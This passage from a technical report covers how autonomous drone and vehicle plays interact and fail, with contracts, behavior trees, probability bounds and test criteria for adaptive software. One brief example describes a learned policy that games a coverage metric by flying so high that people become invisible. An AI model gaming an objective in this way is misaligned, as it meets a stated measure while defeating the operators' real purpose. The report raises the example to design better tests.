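The contracts don't ensure that both aircraft stay where they belong. They also hold when *N* and *S* are both false, so both aircraft can cross the line without violating either contract. Using the contracts to prove that neither aircraft crosses is therefore circular. For safety properties, engineers can often repair the reasoning by making each guarantee hold a moment longer than its assumption.

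Two vehicles deadlock when each must wait for the other to act first. For example, two multirotors might share a base with one landing pad. Multirotor 1 is in the air, and its landing play has it hover until the pad is clear. Multirotor 2 is on the pad, and its relief play keeps it there until multirotor 1 has landed, so that the two never meet in the air. They wait for each other until multirotor 1's battery runs out. Until then every safety property holds, and a five-minute test would reveal nothing wrong.

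Plays can also compete for the same resource. The perimeter play and a convoy escort play can each work with one aircraft, but on a night when only one aircraft can fly, both plays need it. If the software always follows the latest command and the escort was called last, no aircraft watches the fence. If the software alternates between the plays, the aircraft may spend the night flying between the fence and the convoy.

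Competition for a radio channel is harder to notice. Suppose two plays each send 6 megabits of video per second over a link that carries 10. Either play works alone, but together they exceed the link's capacity by 2 megabits per second. If the software queues the excess, the delay grows by 0.2 seconds every second. After two and a half minutes, an alert that joins the end of the queue takes 30 seconds to get through, which is all the time allowed for an alert in the perimeter play's assurance case.

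Separate proofs can still contribute to a guarantee for a team of vehicles if designers plan for it. *On Using Composability Tools for Reliability Analysis of Unmanned Multi-Aircraft Systems* (2020) uses proofs this way for a group of aircraft that must stay close to an intruder without colliding. Doing the same is much harder when different developers wrote the plays at different times.

### The MIT–Cornell collision

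The best-documented interaction failure is a collision between two autonomous cars. On November 3, 2007, DARPA ran 11 autonomous cars from different teams alongside human-driven ones on the streets of a former air base in California. About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's car, Talos, and Cornell's, Skynet, collided at low speed. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the accident from both cars' logs.

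Skynet reached the intersection first. Its software represented the lane as straight-sided shapes drawn between GPS points, and at this sharp turn, concrete barriers took up much of the shape. Sensor errors added an obstacle that did not exist. Skynet backed up, tried again, and stopped to wait for a clear path. Talos came up from behind, and a mapping bug made its software treat the lane as 3 meters too wide. It therefore squeezed past the car DARPA had assigned to follow Skynet instead of queuing behind it, then started to pass Skynet too.

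At that moment Skynet found a clear path and pulled forward at 1.5 meters per second. Talos classified objects as moving only if they exceeded 3 meters per second, because a stationary object can seem to move as a car's view of it changes. It therefore treated Skynet as a fixed obstacle and did not predict where it would go. Skynet's planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the shape representing Skynet's lane. Talos turned right to line up with the road ahead, into Skynet's path. Talos's planner ran out of safe routes about half a second before the impact.

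Fletcher and colleagues blame the collision on "confounding assumptions across the two vehicle architectures". The cars were prototypes, and the mapping bug was an ordinary fault that more thorough tests might have caught. But most of the other causes were trade-offs, and each had worked for hours. Talos would have given way if Skynet had been going faster than 3 meters per second, but a lower threshold would have made Talos react more often to walls that seemed to move. An hour and a half earlier, Talos had collided with Caroline, another slow-moving car that it mistook for a stationary object.

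The race also produced cases of confusion over who should yield. Twice, Talos stopped at an intersection for an approaching car, and the other car stopped too. Talos then calculated that the other car would never arrive, so it set off, but the other car did too. In one case Talos had to brake and turn hard left, and in the other it got through before the second car stopped again.

To break deadlocks, Talos was designed to try passing a stationary vehicle after 10 seconds without progress, if the rules allowed it. A rule like this can replace one hazard with another. When a car got stuck at an intersection, Cornell's Skynet waited behind the queue, then pulled into the oncoming lane and met another robot head-on. DARPA staff paused both cars by radio and released them one at a time. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, an eyewitness account of what appears to be the same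 jam, reports that the Cornell car "froze". The pause command is a more likely explanation than a decision by the car, but onlookers could not tell which it was.

Collaborative Combat Aircraft running different vendors' mission software could meet in much the same way. The 2007 teams had one organizer who could stop every car, and the aircraft may have no equivalent.

### Evidence from aircraft and boats

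In a far deadlier example from aviation, a passenger jet and a cargo jet were converging over southern Germany on July 1, 2002, when an air traffic controller told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, the collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft instructed the passenger jet to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The passenger crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The systems' solution depended on both crews following it, and the rules of the time did not make clear enough that it took priority over a controller's instructions.

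There is much less public evidence about military uncrewed vehicles. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California, and that a rival company's boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. The stall was an ordinary breakdown. The collision would be an interaction failure if the second boat had detected the first and expected it to move on, but not if its sensors had missed it. A month before that test, the Navy had ended another test early and called for help to rescue a tugboat captain, according to a DefenseScoop report summarized in the AI Incident Database's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* (2025).

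A US admiral told reporters after a multinational naval exercise in 2025 that integrating so many autonomous systems had been the hardest part, Janes reported. He also warned that some of the systems are hard to detect, which could put them in conflict with conventional vessels and aircraft.

Published work on playbooks themselves mostly uses models. Giles built three swarm missions from a shared set of tactics and plays. For one of them, a battle between two swarms, a tool that generates possible sequences of events exposed a potentially undesired behavior. Finding this behavior in a model took little effort, which supports modeling other combinations too. But no armed service appears to have published how often combinations of fielded plays fail, so outsiders cannot tell whether such failures are rare or unreported.

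### Hazard analysis for teams

Testing every combination of plays soon becomes impractical. Ten plays make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three that could run at the same time, and each would also need testing in different winds. Analysts therefore need a way to find the dangerous combinations without running them. Two MIT dissertations extend system-theoretic process analysis, the method behind the XQ-58A findings, to teams.

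*Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (Johnson, 2017) adds steps for examining how interdependent decision-makers coordinate. Its guidance lists four types of flawed coordination and nine elements to check, including authority, communication and predictability. Johnson applied the method to bringing uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and to a 2003 friendly-fire accident involving a Patriot missile in Iraq. In both cases, the method added to the findings of the official analyses.

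Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, looks for unsafe combinations of commands from several controllers. The analysis covers four kinds of problem with authority, which could all occur at the fence:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Gap | Two aircraft each leave an intruder for the other to follow |
| Overlap | The perimeter play and the escort play both send commands to aircraft 2 |
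| Transfer | Aircraft 1 hands over its stretch and leaves before aircraft 2 has accepted it |
| Mismatch | A guard thinks aircraft 3 is under manual control, but its play is still running |

The number of combinations grows quickly here too. If three aircraft have five commands each, and each command can be given or withheld, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possibilities. Kopeikin uses abstraction to keep the number manageable and software to automate part of the search. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, the method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This result is encouraging, but the caution about the XQ-58A findings also applies to it.

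Researchers in Norway have applied Johnson's method to real operators in a certification course for Valkyrie, a military system for managing up to three drones (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026, *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*). One operator assigns missions while another handles launch, landing and batteries, and they swap roles during the course. Around these swaps, operators sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague. Alerts from several drones at once led them to miss cues.

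The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a radio link dropped or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor would take priority and whether a drone would continue its task. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that the hazards came from interactions rather than isolated failures by people or software. Their detailed analysis covers two sessions on one day in February 2024, one of them cut short by strong gusts. That is enough to identify plausible hazards and redesign a display, but far too little to estimate how often a combination of plays will go wrong.

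## Which design rules let guarantees survive combination?

To keep one play from breaking another's assumptions, the main design rules make engineers write each assumption down and show what keeps it true.

### Contracts

A contract is a pair of statements about a component such as a play. The assumption *A* describes the surroundings that the play needs, and the guarantee *G* describes what the play delivers in those surroundings. Mathematically, both are sets of behaviors, where a behavior is a complete record of one run. A play *M* meets the contract if each of its behaviors that lies in *A* also lies in *G*:

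*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*.

When the assumption is false, the play owes nothing. Engineers usually build this into the guarantee by adding every behavior outside *A* to *G*, which puts the contract in saturated form. *Reasoning with Deep Contracts*, a poster from the University of Southern California, gives the standard rule for combining two contracts:

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬*G*₁ ∪ ¬*G*₂

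Here ¬*G*₁ means all behaviors outside *G*₁. The first line requires both guarantees to hold. The second requires both assumptions to hold, except on runs where one of the plays has broken its own guarantee. Correct plays never produce such runs, so the environment does not have to prevent them. This exception lets one play's guarantee satisfy the other's assumption. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) extends the rule to any number of contracts. The combined contract is the strongest one that a system is sure to satisfy when each component meets its own.

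The rule exposes the battery mismatch between the search play and the tracking play. Suppose the search uses at most 50 percentage points of charge. Let *b*₀ be the charge when the search starts, *b*₁ the charge at the handover and *b*₂ the charge on landing, all in percent.

| Play | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Search | *b*₀ ≥ 70 | *b*₁ ≥ 20 |
| Tracking | *b*₁ ≥ 30 | *b*₂ ≥ 10 |

If a run starts at 75 percent and reaches the handover at 25 percent, the search has met its guarantee. The tracking play has not violated its own guarantee, because the assumption that guarantee depends on is false. The run therefore lies outside the joint assumption, and the combination guarantees nothing about the landing.

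To repair this, engineers can raise the search play's assumption to *b*₀ ≥ 80 and its guarantee to *b*₁ ≥ 30. Every run that starts with at least 80 percent then either satisfies both plays' assumptions or breaks the search play's guarantee, so it satisfies the joint assumption. The operator is promised that a vehicle starting with at least 80 percent will land with at least 10 percent. Engineers could also prove the tracking play's guarantee for a start at 20 percent, probably with a shorter tracking time, or insert a charging play.

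The rule also correctly handles circular promises, such as when two aircraft each promise to stay in their own half of the base as long as the other does. The joint assumption then includes every behavior except those in which both aircraft cross the dividing line, so engineers still have to rule those out some other way.

Engineers can also work backward from the contract for a whole system and the contracts of its existing parts to find what a missing part must do. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) computes this as the quotient, the weakest requirement on the missing part that still makes the system work. If the system must land with 10 percent after starting with 80, and the tracking play is fixed, the quotient for the search play includes *b*₁ ≥ 30. Someone who thought only about searching when writing the specification would probably leave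 that requirement out.

Damera and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot whose perception software reports people's positions accurately only while the robot turns slowly. A steering controller could meet all its own requirements and still turn the robot fast enough to make those reports inaccurate, even though it relies on them. Tests that replace the perception software with an ideal stand-in would not reveal this problem, because the stand-in is accurate at any turning speed. They have a language model write the controller, which makes a complete specification more important because it is the model's only source of information about the neighboring parts.

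Contracts can also help after the design is finished. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) write contracts for the separate programs in a robot, combine them with rules of inference, and automatically generate runtime monitors from them. They demonstrate this on a rover that inspects a nuclear storage site. On the patrol aircraft, such a monitor could block a call to the tracking play when the charge is below 30 percent. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that engineers still have to validate the contracts against the system's real requirements.

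### Ending where the next play can begin

When plays run one after another, each must end inside the region from which the next is proved to work. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek developed this rule in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (1999), using a robot arm with a flat paddle. The arm had to catch a thrown ball, bounce it along the workspace and over a beam, and bring it to rest at a chosen spot, a task that no single controller could complete.

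Each controller has a goal and a domain, the set of ball states from which it reaches that goal. Controller 1 "prepares" controller 2 if the goal of 1 lies inside the domain of 2. The team started with the final controller, which finishes the task, then added controllers that prepare it, and others that prepare those, until the domains covered the places where a ball might arrive. Among the controllers whose domains contain the ball, the robot always uses the one closest in the chain to the final controller. In theory, every switch brings the ball closer to the final controller's goal, so the ball must reach it. If the ball also cannot leave a domain while that domain's controller is running, and no domain includes a path into the beam, the ball never hits the beam.

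In 60 trials of this design, the robot succeeded 49 times. It lost the ball five times at the beam and six times between catching it and holding it still. The real ball sometimes left domains that in theory it could not leave. Tracking noise also made the robot switch to a wrong controller and back 98 times. The team then added backup controllers with larger domains but no proof, and narrowed the conditions for attempting a catch. The robot succeeded in 57 of the next 60 trials. The backups did not weaken the proof, because they ran only where no proved controller applied. A play library could use the same approach.

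Later work applied the idea to flight paths. A funnel is a region around a planned path that the vehicle stays inside despite bounded disturbances, with one set of states *F*(*t*) for each time *t*. In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016), funnel 2 can follow funnel 1, which lasts *T*₁ seconds, if

*F*₁(*T*₁) ⊂ *F*₂(0).

Suppose a turn at the corner of the fence works from any sideways error up to 10 meters and ends with an error of at most 25 meters. A filming leg works from any error up to 30 meters and ends with an error of at most 8 meters. The leg can follow the turn because 25 is less than 30, and the turn can follow the leg because 8 is less than 10. The aircraft can therefore alternate between them any number of times. A second turn immediately after the first has no guarantee, because 25 is more than 10.

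A planner can shift a funnel to wherever the last one ended, so positions on the map do not have to match. *PiP-X* (2022) explains that for an uncrewed aircraft, the planner only needs to check that the linear and angular velocities match. In *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021), a learned policy scores the available maneuvers, but the planner chooses only among those whose funnels fit.

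This rule greatly reduces the work for a large library. If engineers check that the end states fit at each direct switch they intend to allow, the guarantee holds for sequences of any length. The check has to include every relevant quantity. The turn and the leg can each restore the other's starting position, but neither recharges the battery, so the pair cannot repeat forever without a charging play.

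### Waiting before the next switch

The containment rule assumes that each play runs to its end. When software may switch earlier, requiring each controller to run for a set period before another may replace it, called the minimum dwell time, can stop errors from growing.

Suppose several controllers steer toward the same path, and each one, *t* seconds after taking over, has kept the error below *K*e^(−λ*t*) times its starting value. The constant *K* is at least 1 and allows for an initial overshoot. If every controller runs for at least τ seconds, the error from one switch to the next is multiplied by at most *K*e^(−λτ). This is less than 1 when

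τ > ln *K* / λ.

With *K* = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, a dwell time of 2.8 seconds is enough, whatever order the controllers run in.

An aircraft flying at 25 meters per second covers about 70 meters in 2.8 seconds, so if a recovery controller had to wait that long before taking over, the runtime monitor would need about 70 meters more margin at every limit. A better design lets the recovery controller interrupt the play immediately and requires a wait only before returning to the play. The dwell-time proof does not cover such interruptions, so engineers must show separately that the recovery works from any error the play leaves.

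### Behavior trees

A behavior tree is a common way to switch between plays. Several times a second, in a step called a tick, the software works down from the top of the tree to decide which play should run. Each play returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its children in order, moving to the next only when the current one succeeds, while a fallback node moves to the next only when the current one fails.

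*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) works out when properties of a behavior tree's parts carry over to the whole tree. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the times within which two plays are guaranteed to succeed when each starts in the region its proof covers.

| Combination | Condition | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The second play can start wherever the first succeeds, and never undoes that success | Success within τ₁ + τ₂ |
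| Fallback | The second play ends where the first can start | Success within τ₁ + τ₂, from either starting region |
| Parallel, both must succeed | The plays control separate parts of the system | Success within the longer of the two times |
| Safety guard, then any other play | The other play cannot jump past the guard's region in one step | The guard's safety property |

For example, a humanoid robot has to walk home but may start lying down. Walking takes at most 10 seconds, standing up from sitting takes 4, and sitting up takes 10. Sitting up leaves the robot ready to stand, and standing up leaves it ready to walk, so a fallback node gets it home from any of these positions within 24 seconds. The sequence condition is often harder to meet. A robot that opens a door and then walks through it might bump the door shut on the way, undoing the first action.

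The result about safety guards is the most useful for a play library because it requires almost nothing from the other play. In the book's example, a guard takes over when a robot's battery falls to 20 percent. The other task uses less than 5 percentage points per step, so the guard starts with at least 15 percent. The charging station is at most 100 distance units away, and the robot uses 0.1 points per unit, so it arrives with at least 5 percent. If a headwind doubled the trip's battery use, the robot would run out on the way. *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (2018) uses the same result to put an unproved learned controller behind a guard. *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (2018) likewise places safety checks ahead of other tasks on an underwater vehicle.

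Control could also switch between the guard and the task so quickly that neither makes progress. Colledanchise and Ögren prove that this does not happen at a boundary if at least one of the two plays moves the system away from the boundary and into that play's own region. The battery guard meets this condition because the charge keeps falling on the way to the station, and once there, the guard stays in control until the battery is full.

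### Checking a whole tree

Model checkers can test whether a particular behavior tree has the intended properties. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska and Johnson, 2022) checked a tree of just over 100 nodes. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (2024) reported checking a tree of 20,000 nodes in 32 seconds.

The improvement came mainly from treating a whole tick as one step instead of treating each node as a step. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, compared the two methods in the same tool. With one step per tick, a tree of 2,055 nodes took 2.2 seconds for one type of property and 154 seconds for another. With one step per node, the tool exceeded its five-minute limit on both types at 519 nodes.

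The number of nodes is a poor guide to how hard a design is to check, however. The 20,000-node tree had only 19,996 reachable states. A drone controller with slightly more than 30 nodes had about 7.5 million because it kept track of position and height, and checking its height limit took 87 seconds. A rewrite cut the number of states to about 95,000 and the checking time to half a second.

The drone's original tree also had a serious fault that could stop the drone from landing, as it was supposed to, when its battery became critical. Some nodes stored which child they had been running and resumed it at the next tick, skipping the battery check. A drone already responding to a low battery could therefore miss the critical warning. Colledanchise and Ögren's safety result does not apply to such a tree, because it assumes that the software checks the guard at every tick. An earlier analysis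 of the same example missed the fault because nobody had used the tool to check the battery behavior.

Serbinowska and colleagues also checked trees in which a neural network steered a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid. With a network that matched 99.95 percent of its training examples, the drone never hit an obstacle, but from some positions it stopped and never reached its goal. With a network that matched every example, it always reached its goal. A small error in the network can therefore break the guarantee that the drone reaches its goal without breaking the guarantee that it avoids obstacles.

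These checks cover simplified models in which the drone moves between whole-number positions and nothing around it changes during a tick. The tool also runs "parallel" plays one after another, so it could miss a conflict that arises only when two plays act at the same instant.

### Plays that run at the same time

When two limits apply to one vehicle, the most direct remedy is one joint safe set, in which a single command can always satisfy both. When the multirotor flew into the corner of the fence, each side's monitor acted only when the vehicle was 25 meters from the corner. That timing relied on using all the available braking and swerving to slow the approach to that side, at about 5.7 meters per second squared. The vehicle could not slow its approach to both sides at that rate at once.

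Suppose each monitor is designed for braking of only about 2.83 meters per second squared. The two commands then combine to 4 meters per second squared along the diagonal, which the multirotor can deliver. Both monitors act 50 meters from the corner, and the multirotor stops in time. But when it flies at 20 meters per second straight at one side, the monitor must act 71 meters away instead of 50, ignoring delays.

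*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the permitted actions among several agents in a similar way, so that each agent can choose from its own set without coordinating with the others. Each agent's guarantee depends on all the others, so the contract works only if they all adopt it together. The division also rules out some safe combinations of actions. For example, if either of two aircraft may climb but not both, a fixed division must forbid one of them to climb, even when the other has no need to.

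Priorities among limits are simpler to build. In a behavior tree, a fallback node can rank stopping an overheated robot above recharging it, and recharging above every other task. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren, 2022) also combines trees with control barrier functions to handle conflicting objectives. When limits are ranked, each one below the top needs the extra assumption that higher ones will not take control for too long.

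Designers can make that assumption true with a time budget. The perimeter play can pass the inspection play the spare time on the current lap as a parameter. If the inspection play can guarantee that the aircraft will be back at the fence within that time, the ten-minute guarantee still holds. If it cannot, the software has to refuse the inspection or request a second aircraft.

When plays run on different vehicles, designers can reserve airspace for each one. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, studies traffic management for uncrewed aircraft that works this way. The safety argument has two parts: the protocol never assigns overlapping volumes, and each aircraft stays inside its own. Engineers can prove the first part for a model of the protocol's messages. Where they have no exact model of an aircraft's motion, they check the second part with simulations,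 which give statistical evidence. Hsieh used this division to verify separation between quadrotors and fixed-wing aircraft. When a new type of aircraft joins, engineers need to repeat only the second part.

At the air base, each reserved volume must leave room for the aircraft's recovery maneuver, including the 500 meters to one side that a half turn requires. Reservations don't protect against a private plane that strays over the base.

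Reservations work for other resources too. On the radio link that carries 10 megabits per second, designers could reserve 1 for alerts and 4.5 for each of two video streams. Each play must then be able to work with 4.5 megabits per second instead of 6. A reserved departure lane would help the two multirotors that waited for each other at one landing pad, because the one on the pad could take off while the other hovers. If only one aircraft can fly, no reservation will let it both watch the fence and escort a convoy, so the software should refuse the second call.

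### Adding up probabilities

Most plays have some chance of failing. Suppose an operator calls ten plays in a row, and each fails at most 1 percent of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum, 10 percent, so the sequence succeeds at least 90 percent of the time. Multiplying the success rates gives a slightly better bound, 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4 percent.

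Both calculations are valid only if each play still succeeds 99 percent of the time from the states that earlier plays leave behind. Suppose a play always succeeds with a full battery but succeeds only 90 percent of the time with a low one. If testers start it with a full battery in 90 percent of trials and a low battery in the rest, its average success rate is 99 percent. After a play that always leaves the battery low, its success rate is only 90 percent. If nine such plays run in a row on a low battery after a first play that always succeeds, the chance that the whole sequence succeeds is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent.

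*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) builds this condition into the contract. It defines a subtask's success probability as the lowest probability across all the states in which earlier subtasks can leave the team. Any agent that meets the contract can then replace another. In simulated grid worlds, the teams completed every final evaluation on three benchmarks. Klukas and Neary note that their measured success rates are not certified bounds on the worst case. The subtasks ran one at a time, while idle agents stayed out of the way.

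Certifying a 99 percent success rate for one play with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure. To be 95 percent confident in the rates of all ten plays together, testers can require 99.5 percent confidence in each. That takes about 530 failure-free trials per play, or 5,300 in total. The trials must all start from the least favorable states that an earlier play can leave.

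Testing one fixed sequence takes far fewer trials. If it runs 29 times without a failure, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the whole sequence succeeds at least 90 percent of the time. But ten plays can run in more than 3.6 million orders, too many to test separately. The 5,300 trials are worthwhile when operators need to choose the order themselves.

### Strong for flight control, thin for missions

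Contracts can make large proofs much faster. Cofer, Backes and colleagues (2016) compared two analyses of a drug infusion pump's controller in *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models*. The analysis of the controller as a single model ran for more than an hour and proved only 12 of 19 properties. When the controller was split into components with contracts, the analysis finished in under five minutes.

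The team used the same tool, AGREE, on a NASA flight control system with four redundant channels and on Boeing's uncrewed Little Bird helicopter. Writing the contracts exposed errors in the English requirements before any analysis began. Another check found components whose requirements no implementation could meet. The aircraft that had to stay 50 meters behind a slowing leader without stalling had the same problem, which could be fixed by assuming that the leader never flies slower than 18 meters per second.

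Cofer and colleagues also warn that some requirements are hard to divide among components. Contracts tend to be conservative because each must allow for the worst that neighboring components may do. *Reasoning with Deep Contracts* notes that existing methods handle uncertainty poorly and often lead to overdesign. A base with little airspace or few aircraft may not be able to accommodate all the resulting margins.

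Contracts for missions have developed much more slowly. Slides from Barron Associates, cleared for release in about 2014, describe an Air Force program to build runtime monitors at every level of control in a team of uncrewed aircraft. The lower-level contracts were specific. One guaranteed stable attitude as long as the constraints on the inner control loop held and the inputs were valid. At the top level, where a mission might be to watch three towns and then meet at a given point, the assumption and the guarantee were both listed as "TBD".

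The difference arises because a flight control contract makes assumptions about quantities such as airspeed, which engineers can measure and bound, whereas a mission contract may depend on what an intruder does or how fast a tired guard responds.

Mission contracts have worked best where people control the surroundings. *Reasoning with Deep Contracts* reports planning for warehouses where hundreds of robots move a million products.

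Automotive Research Center's *Provably Correct Fleet Operations and Vehicle SoS Integration with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* describes a project that began in 2026 and addresses the harder military case. The University of Michigan, working with the US Army's ground vehicle center and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, aims to assemble fleets of vehicles with provable guarantees of performance. According to the project plan, engineers have no algorithms for combining contracts whose requirements are probabilities, and describing a vehicle's capabilities as a contract for planning a fleet is new.

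The project will also try to combine contracts with game theory, to cover opponents who adapt and partners with their own interests. According to the plan, nobody has pursued this before. For now, engineers can write useful contracts for batteries, airspace and handovers between plays. But if the perimeter play's contract assumes that intruders come on foot, its guarantees don't apply to an intruder who brings a drone.

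## How is a play tested when it adapts to the situation?

In an adaptive play, the vehicles' actions depend on the situation they meet, so such a play is one way to respond to an intruder who brings a drone. A successful test means something different depending on whether the software chooses among fixed branches, replans in flight, follows a learned policy that engineers fixed before use, or keeps learning in the field.

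### What a past test still tells you

Fixed branches are alternatives that a programmer wrote in advance, such as descending to a lower patrol height if the wind rises above 8 meters per second. The software makes the same choice under the same conditions, so a test result remains good evidence until someone edits the code. For testers, AI that follows rules written by people is "just software", according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). A play with six yes-or-no conditions has 2⁶ = 64 combinations, few enough to test them all. Faults are more likely at the thresholds, where the aircraft may switch back and forth between branches.

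When software replans, it produces a plan that nobody wrote in advance. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes aircraft that took off with one plan, received updates in flight, and then changed their paths and reorganized the whole formation. In a July flight test described by L3Harris (2026), an aircraft responded to electronic threats on a test range without human intervention.

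A small change in circumstances can produce a very different plan. When two aircraft are almost equally close to a stretch of fence, a brief delay can change which one goes, and that may change every later assignment. A past test is therefore little help in predicting the next route, but it does help estimate how often planning fails. If the planner produced valid plans in all 300 situations drawn at random from those that arise in service, it probably fails in fewer than 1 percent of situations in service. A separate program can also check each plan before the aircraft fly it.

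A learned policy is a decision rule produced by machine learning. If it doesn't change during use, the same inputs normally produce the same action, so testers can reproduce a result. But they can't assume the policy will act the same way in a nearly identical situation. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of a vision system that might stop a vehicle whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. Such a system would pass every test that used an ordinary stop sign.

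It isn't always obvious which situations are similar for a learned policy. In the commentary *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Air Force test pilot Greg Search (2026) considers software trained to support ground troops over a rectangular area. The software may adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support mission over an area of another shape. A learned policy's operating envelope should therefore describe the policy's inputs, such as the shape of the zone and the image quality, as well as the mission.

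If the software keeps learning in the field, test results describe only how it behaved when it was tested. The guidebook on autonomous systems describes a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might help among trees but seriously hinder it on bare soil. Software that learns mostly from common events can also get worse at handling the rare ones it was trained for. For example, the perimeter play might handle jamming worse after three quiet months at the fence than it did on the first night.

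For such a play, 300 clean nights amount to one trial each of 300 slightly different plays. If the three aircraft learn separately, their versions of the play also diverge. Testers can still evaluate the learning process by letting 300 simulated copies learn from different histories and then testing each copy. If all of them pass, probably no more than about 1 percent of copies would learn something that fails those tests, as long as real histories resemble the simulated ones.

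### Judging a run when nobody knows the right path

Suppose three aircraft are circling the 12-kilometer fence, evenly spaced in time, and one drops out. The other two could respond in at least three ways. They could continue as before, which leaves a gap twice as long where the third was. One of them could fly an 80-second loop to even out the spacing. Or each could fly back and forth along half the fence.

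| Response | Longest gap in still air | Longest gap in a steady wind of 10 meters per second |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue circling | 320 seconds | 365 seconds |
| One loops to even out the spacing | 240 seconds | 274 seconds |
| Each flies back and forth along half the fence | 511 seconds | About 580 seconds |

The figures for flying back and forth apply once the aircraft have settled into the pattern. All three responses meet the ten-minute guarantee, but a tester who compared the flight with one expected path would fail two of them.

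According to the guidebook on autonomous systems, requirements should describe what a system must do, not how, unless the method is also a clear requirement. In its example, a robot arm must pick up a tool without touching other objects. Engineers who try to specify every detail may write that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool, but these requirements conflict because the tool is an object. For a play, some of the method does matter, as in the Hail Mary pass.

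Testers can deal with this by adding a third type of criterion to outcomes and limits: relations, which compare one run with another. For the loss of one aircraft, the criteria might be:

| Type | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A camera passes every point at least every ten minutes, even during the changeover, or the operator gets an alert within 30 seconds of a lapse |
| Outcome | Within 30 seconds, the operator can see which aircraft has gone and what the others will do |
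| Limit | The remaining aircraft stay in their zone, at least 100 meters apart, with enough fuel to get home |
| Limit | The pictures have at least the detail that the operator requested |
| Limit | The software changes the plan no more than twice in ten minutes |
| Relation | In still air, the longest gap changes by at most 10 seconds if a different aircraft drops out |
| Relation | The longest gap stays the same if testers rotate the map, the wind and the starting positions together by 90 degrees |
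| Relation | Starting with a fourth aircraft never makes the longest gap longer |

Without the limit on picture detail, a policy trained only to pass a camera over every point might learn to fly so high that a person on the ground would be invisible.

Checking relations between runs, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, is useful because nobody has to know the right answer for either run. Suppose the longest gap is 320 seconds when the team starts with three aircraft and 400 seconds when it starts with four. Both gaps are within the promised ten minutes, but an extra aircraft shouldn't make the patrol worse, so the planner probably has a fault. Similarly, a program that swaps north and east when it corrects for wind might pass on the original map and fail on the rotated one.

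Some differences between runs are harder to judge. If the aircraft drops out one second later, the software might choose to fly back and forth instead of circling, and the longest gap would jump from 320 to 511 seconds. Neither run is a failure, but an operator could hardly have foreseen the difference. Testers should decide before the trials whether to accept such jumps.

Testers should also record the measured margin on every run, because a simple "pass" doesn't show how close a response is to failing. In a wind of 10 meters per second, continuing to circle leaves 235 seconds to spare, while flying back and forth leaves about 20.

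### Four practices and their weaknesses

The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends several practices for systems that nobody can test completely before use. One is task-based certification, which resembles the way a trainee pilot earns qualifications. Testers approve the system for a few tasks in limited conditions, then add tasks and conditions as the evidence grows. They might first approve the perimeter play for circling with three aircraft in light wind, then for continuing after one aircraft is lost, and later for following an intruder.

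The guidebook warns that realistic scenarios take time to build and that scoring complex decisions can be subjective. Choosing the tasks is also difficult, because people tend to divide missions as pilots do. Search's manual would instead divide them by what matters to the software, such as staying inside a boundary. An approval to "patrol" a base would be misleading if every test area was rectangular and the base was not. Approving tasks separately also leaves the handovers between them untested.

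Cognitive instrumentation means recording the software's internal decisions, including how it interpreted the situation and which options it compared. If an aircraft turns away from an intruder, the recording might show that the camera software missed the person, or that it detected the person but the planner gave more weight to saving fuel. The flight path is the same in both cases, so testers need the recording to tell whether to fix the camera software or the planner.

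If the software makes ten decisions a second, an eight-hour night produces 288,000 records per aircraft. That is far more than anyone can read, so testers need other software to pick out the important ones. For a learned policy, the records may also do little to explain a decision. They might show that a left turn scored 0.7 and a right turn 0.3, but not what in the picture led to those scores. Developers also have to build the recording into the software, which adds cost and complexity.

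Growth curves track failures as testing continues and engineers make repairs. A common model in reliability engineering assumes that the total number of failures after *t* hours is

*N*(*t*) = *at*^*b*.

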